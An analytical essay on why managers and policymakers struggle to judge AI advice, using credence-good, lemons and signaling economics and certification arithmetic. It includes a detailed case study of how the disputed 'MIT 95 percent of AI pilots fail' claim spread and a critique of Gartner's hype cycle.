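# The market for AI expertise and which AI safety ideas reach managers and policymakers

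## Why buyers of AI advice cannot easily judge it

The market for AI expertise is the trade in advice, audits, certificates, training and commentary about artificial intelligence. Its customers are practitioners, meaning the managers, compliance officers, legislators and regulators who decide how organizations and governments buy, use or regulate AI. Few of them can check a technical claim themselves, so their beliefs about AI's dangers and the precautions they adopt depend partly on whom they hire and whom they happen to hear. A safety idea (a claim about AI's risks or limits, or a method for reducing them) has little effect until someone with the power to spend money or make rules acts on it.

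A hospital manager who is about to buy software that flags patients at risk of sepsis might want an outside adviser to tell her what could go wrong with it. Two firms bid, and each sends a polished sample report with a list of risks, a section on bias and a monitoring plan. One firm employs people who have tested such software and know where it fails. The other put its report together from the first firm's website. The two reports may look equally good to the manager, because she could only notice that a list leaves out an important risk if she already knew about that risk.

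A hospital manager buying AI advice probably has little in-house help in judging it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of research on hospital AI, reports that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern it, and that 65 percent used predictive models while only 44 percent assessed biases. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely* describes a survey of 25 health system executives in which 92 percent of organizations reported evaluating outside AI tools before deployment, but their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots.

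Waiting for results does not help buyers much either. *From model failure to system harm*, an analysis of safety in medical AI, points out that counts of AI incidents lack a reliable denominator, such as how often the software ran without trouble, and often cannot isolate the AI's part in the harm. Voluntary reports also miss many adverse events. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* cites a review of inpatient records that found adverse events in about 23.6 percent of cases, far more than voluntary reporting usually finds. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision software, describes how software that issues no alert for a patient who is getting worse also logs nothing, and the hospital records the missed diagnosis as the clinician's omission.

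Serious failures are rare, which makes advice even harder to judge. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious failure happens in 5 percent of years under a poor adviser and in 2 percent under a good one. The good adviser's clients face less than half the risk, but in any given year 98 percent of them and 95 percent of the poor adviser's clients would have no serious failure. Each year without one multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. A manager who initially thought her adviser was 20 percent likely to be good would, after ten such years in a row, have reason to raise that to only about 25 percent.

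Even researchers with far better data than a buyer has struggle to judge advice. *Changes in Nonprofit Hospitals' Finances, Operations, and Quality of Care* (Bruch, Fang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 306 American hospitals that hired management consultants for the first time with 513 matched hospitals that hired none, and found no systematic improvement in finances, operations or patient outcomes. Nonprofit hospitals spent more than $7.8 billion on these firms, about $15.7 million for the average client, according to UChicago Medicine's *Nonprofit hospitals spend billions on management consultants with no clear effect*. These were general management consultants, not AI specialists, and the result does not prove their advice was bad. Smith School of Business' *The consultant conundrum for hospital leaders* responds that hospitals are poor at carrying out recommendations, so the study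 may have measured the clients' failure to act more than the quality of the advice.

Some advice is worth paying for. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) used Belgian tax records of transactions between businesses from 2002 to 2023 and found that firms that hired consultants became more productive and raised average wages by 2.7 percent. But detecting this took two decades of records from a whole country, and the result is an average over many advisers, which doesn't much help a manager choose between two of them.

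### Credence goods, lemons and signals

AI advice is what economists call a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. The term goes back to Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). By contrast, a shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. The usual example of a credence good is a repair. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a car's owner sees only whether it now runs. If it does, he cannot tell whether the mechanic replaced an engine that needed a small adjustment (overtreatment) or made the adjustment and billed him for an engine (overcharging). AI risk advice is harder to judge than car repair, because a car that still won't start at least exposes a mechanic who did too little, while a hospital with inadequate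 AI safeguards may run for years without visible trouble.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that such a market can keep its experts honest if customers are alike, it costs less to have the same expert diagnose and treat, and either the customer can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. AI advice tends to fail the last condition. A client can verify that a report arrived but can hardly verify that anyone did the testing behind it, and an adviser is liable only if the client can trace a later harm back to the advice.

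*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) shows how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good sellers out of a market. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad (the "lemons"), but buyers know only the average quality, so good and bad cars sell at one price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality on offer falls, which lowers the price further. In the paper's numerical example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at any price *p* up to 2, only cars with quality below *p* are for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only 0.75*p*, so no car sells.

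Applied to advisers instead of cars, Akerlof's argument suggests that a real specialist, who can earn more elsewhere, has the least reason to accept a fee that reflects the average adviser. The analogy is imperfect because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, whereas an incompetent adviser may sincerely believe in his own advice, which probably makes him more persuasive. The market for AI advice has not collapsed, either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in British AI assurance, the business of testing and vouching for AI systems, and valued the industry at about £1 billion in 2024. It also called the quality of what they sell "currently unclear", which apparently has not stopped the market from growing quickly.

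Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing or certification as institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee works only if the buyer can identify a failure, and a brand name disciplines its owner only if customers find out that what they bought was poor. Both protect buyers weakly when quality stays hidden, so buyers rely heavily on credential signals, which are visible marks such as a university name, a certificate or a prize from which they infer competence.

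Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that such a mark carries information only if it costs the less able more. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs the weaker worker 1, in money, time and effort, and costs the abler worker one half. Reaching *y*\* raises either worker's pay by 1. It costs the weaker worker *y*\*, so he doesn't do it if *y*\* is above 1. It costs the abler worker *y*\*/2, so he does it if *y*\* is below 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds of worker perfectly, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example. If *y*\* is below 1, both kinds get the education and it doesn't distinguish them. A weekend course with an exam that almost anyone can pass also fails to distinguish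 them, even if its fee is high, as long as everyone pays the same fee and the higher pay covers it.

Spence also assumed that the employer learns, some time after hiring, what the worker can do, and revises his beliefs about education accordingly. Buyers of a credence good get little such feedback, so a mistaken faith in a credential can last a long time.

A signal can also stop working when it becomes easy to produce, and AI has done this to the well-written proposal, one of the signals that buyers of advice use. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire for one-off tasks. Before language models came into wide use, an application one standard deviation more tailored to the job than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26, and tailoring predicted who would finish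 the job. Afterward, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted success. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market with no such signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The effect may not be universal, since the economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI writing blurs the difference between strong and weak candidates under some conditions and sharpens it under others.

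### What a certificate is worth

A certificate's usefulness to a buyer depends on who fails to get it. If 20 of 100 advisers are competent, and 80 percent of the competent advisers and 40 percent of the others hold a certificate, then 16 competent advisers and 32 others hold one. A manager who picks a certificate holder at random therefore has a one in three chance of getting a competent adviser. That is better than the one in five chance she would have if she picked from all 100, but she is still more likely to hire the wrong person.

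Now let the certifier be stricter, so that only 5 percent of the incompetent hold the certificate. That is 4 people. The holders number 20, of whom 16 are competent, and the chance is 80 percent. The competent advisers are no better than before and no more of them are certified. The whole gain comes from keeping the others out, which is Spence's condition in another form. In symbols, with *C* for competent and *H* for holding the certificate, Bayes' rule gives

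P(*C* | *H*) = P(*H* | *C*) P(*C*) / [P(*H* | *C*) P(*C*) + P(*H* | not *C*) P(not *C*)].

The certificate raises the buyer's confidence only if P(*H* | *C*) is greater than P(*H* | not *C*). In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) derives this condition for the privacy and safety seals that websites display. He tests it with data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up to web forms and installed downloads to see what followed. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4 percent of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer of seals, were untrustworthy, against 2.5 percent of the rest, so the inequality was reversed. Bad sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe had little reason to turn them away because its income came from the companies it certified. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements carried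 some positive information.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that on average 12 percent of applicants fail to earn its seal and that every certified site has to change something first. Both claims could be true without answering Edelman, since TRUSTe could still have rejected the wrong applicants. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things like junk mail, which TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, though a customer who sees a trust seal is unlikely to have those rules in mind. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.

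AI assurance does not yet have a recognized seal of quality, even a disputed one. The UK government found it hard to judge the quality of the existing certificates, none of which came from an organization accredited by the national accreditation service. In June 2026, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), published by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, reported that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. A consortium that includes techUK was then beginning work on a code of ethics and a skills framework.

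### The adviser who sells the remedy, and the one everybody has heard

Even a competent adviser may give bad advice if the advice determines what he sells next. A mechanic who diagnoses the fault and also does the repair earns more from a large fault than a small one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Patients who could judge the advice, or who lived with someone who could, apparently had less surgery. An AI adviser has the same incentive as the mechanic when it assesses a company's risks and also sells the governance software, staff training or yearly audit it recommends.

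Medicine partly addresses this conflict of interest by separating doctors from pharmacies, so that whoever prescribes a drug does not profit from selling it. Separating AI advice from the work that follows can raise the price, because a firm that has spent a month inside a hospital's systems can often fix them for less than a second firm that has to begin again. The conflict can lead advisers to understate risks as well as exaggerate them, since an adviser who hopes to be hired to install the AI has reason to find its risks manageable. In government, the related danger is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer the regulator toward their own interests.

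Reach, the number of people who see a message, also affects which claims managers trust, whatever their quality. A manager who cannot weigh claims on their merits has to rely on those that get to her, and the ones she has heard many times feel established. Five articles that repeat one press release add no evidence to it, but she would need to trace their sources to find that out. Popularity is a reasonable guide to restaurants, where the other diners have eaten the food, but a poor one to credence goods, because the other buyers could not judge the quality either. Reach also fails Spence's test badly. A careless commentator can often get heard as easily as a careful one, and perhaps more easily, since the careful one spends time checking and has duller things to report.

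### How ideas spread from one organization to the next

Practitioners also watch each other. Diffusion is the spread of an idea or rule from one organization or government to others because one adopter's choice influences the next. Ten states could pass the same law without diffusion if each reacted on its own to the same scandal. Gilardi (2016) makes this distinction between diffusion, which is a process, and convergence, which is an outcome.

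Political scientists and sociologists usually describe four mechanisms of policy diffusion, and *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) reviews the theory behind each. Learning happens when a government updates its view of a policy after seeing how it worked elsewhere. Competition happens when a government acts because rivals' policies threaten to draw away business or investment. Coercion happens when someone with power over a government imposes a policy or attaches money to it. Imitation, which many scholars call emulation, happens when a government copies an admired or prominent one without much regard to results. The consensus Gilardi reports covers learning, competition and emulation but not coercion.

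Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four ways that three kinds of antismoking policy spread among the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. Cities learned from earlier adopters, responded to economic competition from nearby cities, were coerced by state governments and imitated larger cities. Imitation was shorter-lived than the other three. In companies, the closest equivalent to imitation is management fashion, a technique that managers adopt for a time because others present it as modern and rational.

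A city can look up some effects of a smoking ban, such as changes in restaurant takings. There is usually much less to look up for AI safeguards, for the same reasons that the hospital manager cannot easily judge AI advice. This ought to weaken learning and leave more room for the other three. That is an inference from the theory and could be wrong, because copying a big city that has employed good experts may be a sensible shortcut for a small city that cannot afford any.

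Testing whether credentials, payment and reach determine which AI safety ideas spread means tracing particular ideas from their source to the people who acted on them. For each idea, this involves finding out who made the claim, whether it spread through a credential, a paying client or sheer reach, how sound it was, and what was added or lost along the way. If these factors decide the matter, a weak claim with a famous name attached should travel about as far as a strong one, and a correction should reach far fewer people than the original claim. There are two rival explanations. Ideas may spread because practitioners recognize that they are right, in which case well-supported claims should outlast weak ones, and a claim should fade once someone has publicly refuted it. Alternatively, officials may adopt whatever remedy is available after an accident or scandal, in which case adoption should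 cluster after the event and look much the same whoever promoted the remedy.

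## The claim that 95 percent of company AI pilots fail

In August 2025 journalists told managers that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found that 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code) were failing. A manager deciding whether to buy an AI system could use this claim about AI's limits without understanding the technology. The research does not show that 95 percent of pilots failed. Critics have instead put the success rate at about a quarter, but that figure probably rests on about three companies.

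Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The GenAI Divide* that companies had put $30 to $40 billion into generative AI and that "95% of organizations are getting zero return." They had ties to Project NANDA (Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture), which started at the MIT Media Lab. The project builds software that lets AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, find each other and work together. Between January and June 2025, Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They labeled the findings preliminary.

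### From Project NANDA to the boardroom

The claim began to spread widely on August 18, when Estrada (2025), in *MIT report*, told the finance chiefs who read Fortune's CFO Daily newsletter that 95 percent of generative AI pilots were failing. She had interviewed Challapally and wrote that the authors blamed the way companies used the tools more than the AI models. But she described a much larger sample than the authors did, with 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. These figures may reflect a broader count of the same research, but nothing in the published text matches them. Kahn (2025), Fortune's AI editor, repeated the sample figures three days later in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that dozens of other outlets did the same and that Fortune never corrected the record.

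The claim changed as others passed it on. On August 21, Axios' *MIT study on AI profits rattles tech investors* (2025) gave the base as 300 public AI initiatives and left out the interviews, which apparently produced the 5 percent success figure. A day later, Semafor's *AI fails to bring businesses returns, report says* (2025) referred to organizations instead of initiatives, reporting that 95 percent of more than 300 saw no financial return. *MIT paper states fewer than one-in-ten firms see return on AI investment* (2025), from the consulting industry news site Consultancy.uk, opened by calling MIT globally renowned and said that only 5 percent of companies investing in AI made a profit from it.

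By the autumn, people were basing management advice on the claim. In November, Walch (2025) cited it in *Why your AI projects keep failing* to explain why companies needed to run their AI projects differently. She worked for the Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers. People were still quoting the figure in speeches and board meetings in January 2026.

Corrections were available almost from the start. In the week of the release, VentureBeat reported that the press had deeply misunderstood the statistic. Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor who had read the text several times and found no support for the 95 percent figure. Werbach asked Project NANDA to release its data or retract the report. According to Raynovich, dozens of LinkedIn posts repeating the press coverage buried Werbach's critique. Walch's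 column appeared nearly three months later with the original figure intact. This is what one would expect if reach matters more than accuracy, although nobody seems to have counted how many practitioners saw the claim and how many saw a correction.

### Redoing the arithmetic

The 5 percent comes from a chart of how far organizations had got with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with custom tools that do a particular job inside a company, such as analyzing contracts. The last column of the table below is the share of organizations that succeeded divided by the share that ran a pilot.

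| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95 percent failure figure includes organizations that never piloted a custom tool. Out of every 100 organizations, 80 ran no pilot, 20 did, and 5 of those 20 succeeded. For chatbots, Challapally and colleagues counted only organizations that had run pilots, and reported that about 83 percent went from pilot to implementation (the rounded figures in the chart give 80). The same method gives 25 percent for custom tools. But they wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions," and said in their summary that only 5 percent of AI pilots were extracting millions in value. Estrada's headline therefore had some basis in what they wrote.

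A quarter is the right reading of the chart, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often AI pilots work, because the chart counts organizations and an organization can run many pilots. If each of the 20 organizations had run five pilots, and each of the 5 successful ones had got one tool into use, only 5 of 100 pilots would have succeeded and 95 percent would have failed. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not publish the number of pilots. They did ask executives how many pilots their organizations had launched since January 2024 and how many of those were in use at scale, so they may have the data to settle the question.

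The sample is also tiny. The authors say that the chart's figures come from individual interviews and that sample sizes vary by category. If the base is all 52 interviews, then 20 percent is about 10 organizations and 5 percent is about 3. Three successes out of ten is 30 percent, and a single interview going the other way would have made it 20 or 40 percent. One standard measure of this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed one. For an observed rate *p* among *n* cases, the 95 percent interval is

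[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or roughly 11 to 60 percent. So the data are compatible with anything from nine in ten pilots failing to most of them succeeding. If the 153 survey responses also fed into the chart, there would be about 10 successes among 41 organizations, and the interval would narrow to about 14 to 39 percent. Both intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes a random sample, and people who attend industry conferences and agree to talk about their AI projects are not a random sample. *The GenAI Divide* mentions confidence intervals calculated "where applicable" but gives none for the 5 percent figure.

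It's also hard to tell what counted as a success. The GenAI Divide defines it next to the chart as a tool that users or executives said had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead defines it as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot. Wiblin calls this an insanely high bar, since a tool that breaks even, or that will pay for itself next year, counts as a failure. He is right about the wording, but an executive's remark may have been enough evidence to meet it. Werbach's more basic objection is that a tool can miss this standard without having a return of zero. Wiblin goes too far when he concludes that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit, because a productivity gain that users noticed would also have qualified.

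The finding that managers could most easily act on has a similar problem. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, against about 33 percent for tools that companies built themselves. If those are success rates, the overall rate must lie between 33 and 67 percent, which rules out both 5 and 25 percent. In their table, however, nearly the same numbers are labeled as shares of deployments, which would mean that two thirds of the tools in use came from outside. Three successes, two with outside tools and one with an internal tool, would produce exactly those percentages, though that explanation is a guess. Challapally and colleagues also admit that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind there were, which is needed to calculate a success rate. They warn that the companies that bought tools may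 have been better at running projects. Estrada, Kahn and Axios all reported the advantage of buying without that warning.

A finding that got less attention was that workers at over 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official subscription. VentureBeat took this as a sign of the fastest and most successful adoption of a technology in corporate history, which is a lot to conclude from the same small sample. The written summary of Wiblin's episode changes the finding to over 90 percent of *staff*, a much stronger claim. One of the authors' charts is easy to read that way, but elsewhere they put personal use at over 40 percent of knowledge workers.

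### What the authors were building and what MIT vouched for

Challapally and colleagues concluded that most company AI tools fail because they don't remember, learn or adapt, and that agents would solve this. They named NANDA among the frameworks that would determine which vendors could help companies, and warned that companies were running out of time to act. According to Wiblin, two of the four authors were an MIT professor and a postdoctoral fellow working on agent frameworks, the third was a Microsoft product manager who worked on agents, and the fourth was a startup founder developing agent systems to sell. They thus had an interest in the solution they recommended. Their advice to buy from outside partners also favored companies selling such systems.

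Wiblin objects that the authors disclosed no conflict of interest. But NANDA's name is on the cover and the acknowledgments describe what the project builds, so a careful reader could have inferred the conflict. Kahn pointed out the incentive in Fortune that same week, but said he saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its results. The authors may well have believed everything they wrote. Some of their critics had commercial interests too. Raynovich's firm, Futuriom, was compiling a database of more than 130 AI case studies for a research service, and he acknowledged that the database favored successful projects.

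Many people who repeated the claim probably never saw the report. Wiblin says the link to it led to a Google form that asked for personal details and the reader's plans for the "agentic web" (an internet on which AI agents deal with each other), as a company might ask a prospective customer. Raynovich also complained about the form. Still, VentureBeat was discussing the 26-page text within days, so some copies did get out, and MIT's website had the report, or at least a page for it, from August 18 to September 16.

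The authors were more careful in their caveats than in their summary. They described the figures as "directionally accurate" and noted that organizations willing to discuss their AI projects might differ from those that declined. They also said six months might be too short to judge a complex system, which would make their success rates too low. Estrada's article included none of these caveats.

MIT clarified the report's standing only in December 2025, after an analyst pressed the university about it. Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and described the result as "unpublished, non-peer-reviewed work." As far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted it for peer review. Tod Machover, the Media Lab's faculty director, called it preliminary and said the researchers had posted it briefly to invite feedback. By then practitioners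 had been hearing about "the MIT study" for four months. The report had MIT's name on its cover, although the authors had stated that the views were theirs and not their employers'.

### What the MIT name added

Researchers who already work at MIT can easily put its name on an informal report, so the name was a weak signal of this report's quality. It is harder to establish whether the name made the claim spread. Kahn comes closest to testing this by pointing to earlier surveys that had similarly gloomy results but no negative effect on the stock market. By his account, the consulting firm Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global, a financial data company, found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of their generative AI pilots.

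Capgemini's figure implies that 12 percent of pilots reached production, about half of the one quarter shown in the NANDA chart. If the two figures are comparable at all, the report that alarmed investors was the more encouraging one. This fits the idea that the claim spread because of the MIT name, but it is weak evidence, because the two cases differed in other ways. "Zero return" is more frightening than "did not reach production," and Estrada wrote for finance chiefs, who decide on budgets. By August 2025, spending on AI was also far larger than in 2023, and many people expected the slump in enthusiasm that the research firm Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment. A proper test would show similar managers the same findings attributed to different institutions.

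The most dramatic effect people attribute to the report is a fall in technology stocks, but the link is doubtful. On Tuesday, August 19, the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent, its largest one-day drop in three weeks. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 3.5 percent and Palantir, a data analytics company, lost 9.4 percent. Nolan (2025), in *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI*, wrote that the report had apparently helped spark the selloff. Nusca (2025), in *Just don’t call it an AI bubble*, suggested that the report might have started to sink in, but allowed that the drop was perhaps just a small correction.

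Several other things were worrying investors. Late the previous week Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had compared enthusiasm for AI to the dotcom bubble and predicted that some investors would lose a lot of money. *AI anxiety has sent markets into a tizzy* (Smith, 2025) reported that Palantir's drop, the steepest that Nusca listed, came after an attack by Andrew Left, a short-seller, meaning an investor who profits when a share price falls. Meta was reportedly splitting up its AI division, and the US government was demanding a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Axios added that traders were waiting for a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve, that August and September are volatile months for stocks, and that prices had been climbing for a long time.

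In a story carried by KEYT, a California television station, CNN found no explicit catalyst for the week's decline, though investors told CNN that Altman's remarks and the MIT report could be adding to the negative mood. Estrada's newsletter had gone out before the market opened on Monday, so investors had a full trading day to react to it before Tuesday's fall. The effect was also brief. Fortune (2025) reported at the start of September that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, had ended August close to where it began. Kahn thought that nervous investors had been looking for a reason to sell and had read only the headlines. If so, the report mainly gave them an excuse to sell, and other bad news might have done the same.

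### What companies have gained from AI since

The 95 percent figure was wrong, but the looser claim that most companies had yet to measure much benefit from AI has held up fairly well. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and about 80 percent reported no measurable effect of AI on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. This is far better evidence than 52 interviews, because the sample is more than a hundred times larger and the question is clearer. The survey still relies on firms' own reports, and it doesn't support the 95 percent figure, because a company can have a customer service tool that easily pays for itself and truthfully report no measurable effect on the productivity of the whole firm.

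In June 2026, Axios' *The business of AI's 4 harsh realities* reported a study by the consulting firm Bain that found AI was paying off far less than companies had expected. Chief executives were also complaining about its cost. Bain advises companies on AI, so it may gain from telling them they are using it badly. A return below expectations can still be good, particularly if the expectations came from the software's sellers.

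The companies in the NANDA study mostly reported on tools that ran on models from 2024 and early 2025. Even a careful measurement of those tools would be a poor guide to the much more capable tools that companies can buy now.

Some of the benefit may never show up in company accounts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving American consumers about $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. It also reports that nearly 53 percent of the population had adopted the technology within three years of its mass-market release, faster than the personal computer or the internet. If an employee drafts her reports with her own chatbot account and goes home an hour earlier, she is better off, but her employer's profit does not change, and an executive answering a survey would have no gain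 to report.

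## Gartner's hype cycle and its categories for AI risk

Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, uses its hype cycle to chart how expectations of a technology rise, fall and settle. In 2024 it wrote that generative AI was past the cycle's Peak of Inflated Expectations, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*. Managers who heard in August 2025 that 95 percent of AI pilots were failing already had a name for what seemed to be happening, the Trough of Disillusionment. Gartner also places kinds of AI risk work on the curve, so a manager who cannot judge a safeguard may still know whether Gartner considers it overhyped.

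### The five phases and how Gartner assigns them

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995. David Gerard, a writer critical of the blockchain industry, traces it to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick, who had noticed that publicity for a new technology peaks well before the technology is very useful to a company's computing department. Fosdick thought only some technologies had a future. Gartner's version was more hopeful. Linden and Fenn (2003) wrote in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* that it establishes the expectation that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment.

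In Linden and Fenn's account, the curve starts at the Technology Trigger, when a breakthrough, demonstration or press release draws attention to something that usually exists only in a laboratory. Press coverage climbs to the Peak of Inflated Expectations, where many small vendors sell the technology and most large companies are still only investigating it. Early products disappoint, some trials fail in public, and the technology slides into the Trough of Disillusionment, where vendors merge or go under and journalists lose interest. On the Slope of Enlightenment, the remaining vendors sell better products to companies that have worked out what the technology is good for. The Plateau of Productivity begins when roughly 30 percent of the intended buyers have adopted or are adopting the technology. Linden and Fenn estimated that a technology normally takes five to eight years to move through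 the curve, and that a slow one can take up to two decades.

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. In the early phases they go mainly by how much hype it is getting, and later they give more weight to maturity, performance and adoption, so the two ends of the curve mostly measure different things. Linden and Fenn labeled the vertical axis "visibility," but Gartner now says it measures expectations. It also says the analysts draw on surveys and on conversations with technology suppliers and Gartner's clients. Gartner publishes no formula, so outsiders could not calculate a technology's position from the same information.

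The analysts do not seem to apply the 30 percent rule strictly, either. In May 2026 Chi-gyu Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, described a Gartner chart of 30 generative AI technologies, none of which had reached the Plateau. Applications such as coding assistants were still on the Slope, even though more than half of their target market had adopted them. Gartner may have changed its threshold since 2003, or the analysts may have been weighing worries about copyright and inaccurate output. A client who waited for the Plateau as a sign that about a third of similar companies used a technology would have waited too long.

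### Who pays Gartner

Gartner had revenue of about $6.5 billion in 2025 from research, conferences and consulting, most of it from research subscriptions. Its customers include companies and government agencies that buy technology, and companies that sell it. Buyers pay for help in choosing. Vendors pay to learn what their customers are hearing, to get time with the analysts, to exhibit at Gartner's conferences and to hand out copies of reports that suit them. The software company Hyland, for example, offers prospective customers a free copy of Gartner's chart for AI agents on a page titled *2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Agentic AI*. Spotlight AR, a firm that helps vendors deal with analysts, advises them in *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* to use the AI hype cycle to align their products and messaging with the direction of the market.

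Gartner denies that a vendor's spending affects what its analysts write. Two vendors have sued over their placement on another Gartner chart, the Magic Quadrant, which sorts the sellers of a product into leaders and others. A federal judge dismissed the suit that ZL Technologies brought in 2009. NetScout alleged in 2014 that Gartner favored vendors that bought its services, and lost in Connecticut's supreme court in 2020. In both cases the courts treated the placement as opinion, so they did not decide whether money influences the analysts. In Linden and Fenn's report, Gartner disclaims all warranties and makes the reader solely responsible for using the material. Gartner's clients therefore don't get the kind of guarantee that Akerlof thought could protect buyers.

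The hype cycle plots technologies, not companies, so a vendor has less to gain from trying to buy a position on it. A vendor can gain more when Gartner creates a new category.

According to Gartner's *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*, the firm publishes more than 130 hype cycles a year, covering over 1,900 innovations. Vendors can try to lead each new category, and buyers can ask about it.

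### Whether technologies follow the curve

In the best-known academic test, *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found histories that did not consistently fit the model. They suggested extending older models of how technologies mature to include the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve. Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* and reported flaws in method and information gathering, along with some benefits.

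In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual hype cycle charts. His firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, says the predictions held up "not that well." Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the curve. He argued that people think it does because they remember the technologies that succeeded and unconsciously improve their memory of past predictions.

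*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, published in The Economist in August 2024, extended Mullany's work. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again. If the technologies that rise again are the same ones that complete the cycle, and *t* is the share that ever enters the trough, then 0.4*t* = 0.2 and *t* is one half. Half of breakthrough technologies would skip the trough, a fifth would go through it and recover, and three in ten would stay there. A manager who knew only that a technology was in the trough should give it a 40 percent chance of recovery.

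These numbers are rough because they depend on Gartner's placements, which Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania called "vibe-based data." A technology can also leave the charts without failing. Linden and Fenn describe technologies that are absorbed into other products or merge under a new name, as machine learning and statistical regression merged into data mining in the 1990s. Counting these as failures would overstate how many technologies fail in the trough. Some successful technologies barely appeared on the charts. Gerard notes that smartphones appeared on the Slope in 2006, apparently without having been through a Peak.

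Linden and Fenn could explain most exceptions to the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies bypass the Peak and the Trough, "phoenix" technologies go around the cycle repeatedly, and others become extinct before the Plateau. Their phoenixes in 2003 included artificial intelligence and intelligent agents. The model allows so many routes that hardly any technology's history could count against it. The Economist doubted that generative AI would follow the usual story of recovery, but companies have since adopted it widely, so the newspaper's own base rate was a poor guide in this case.

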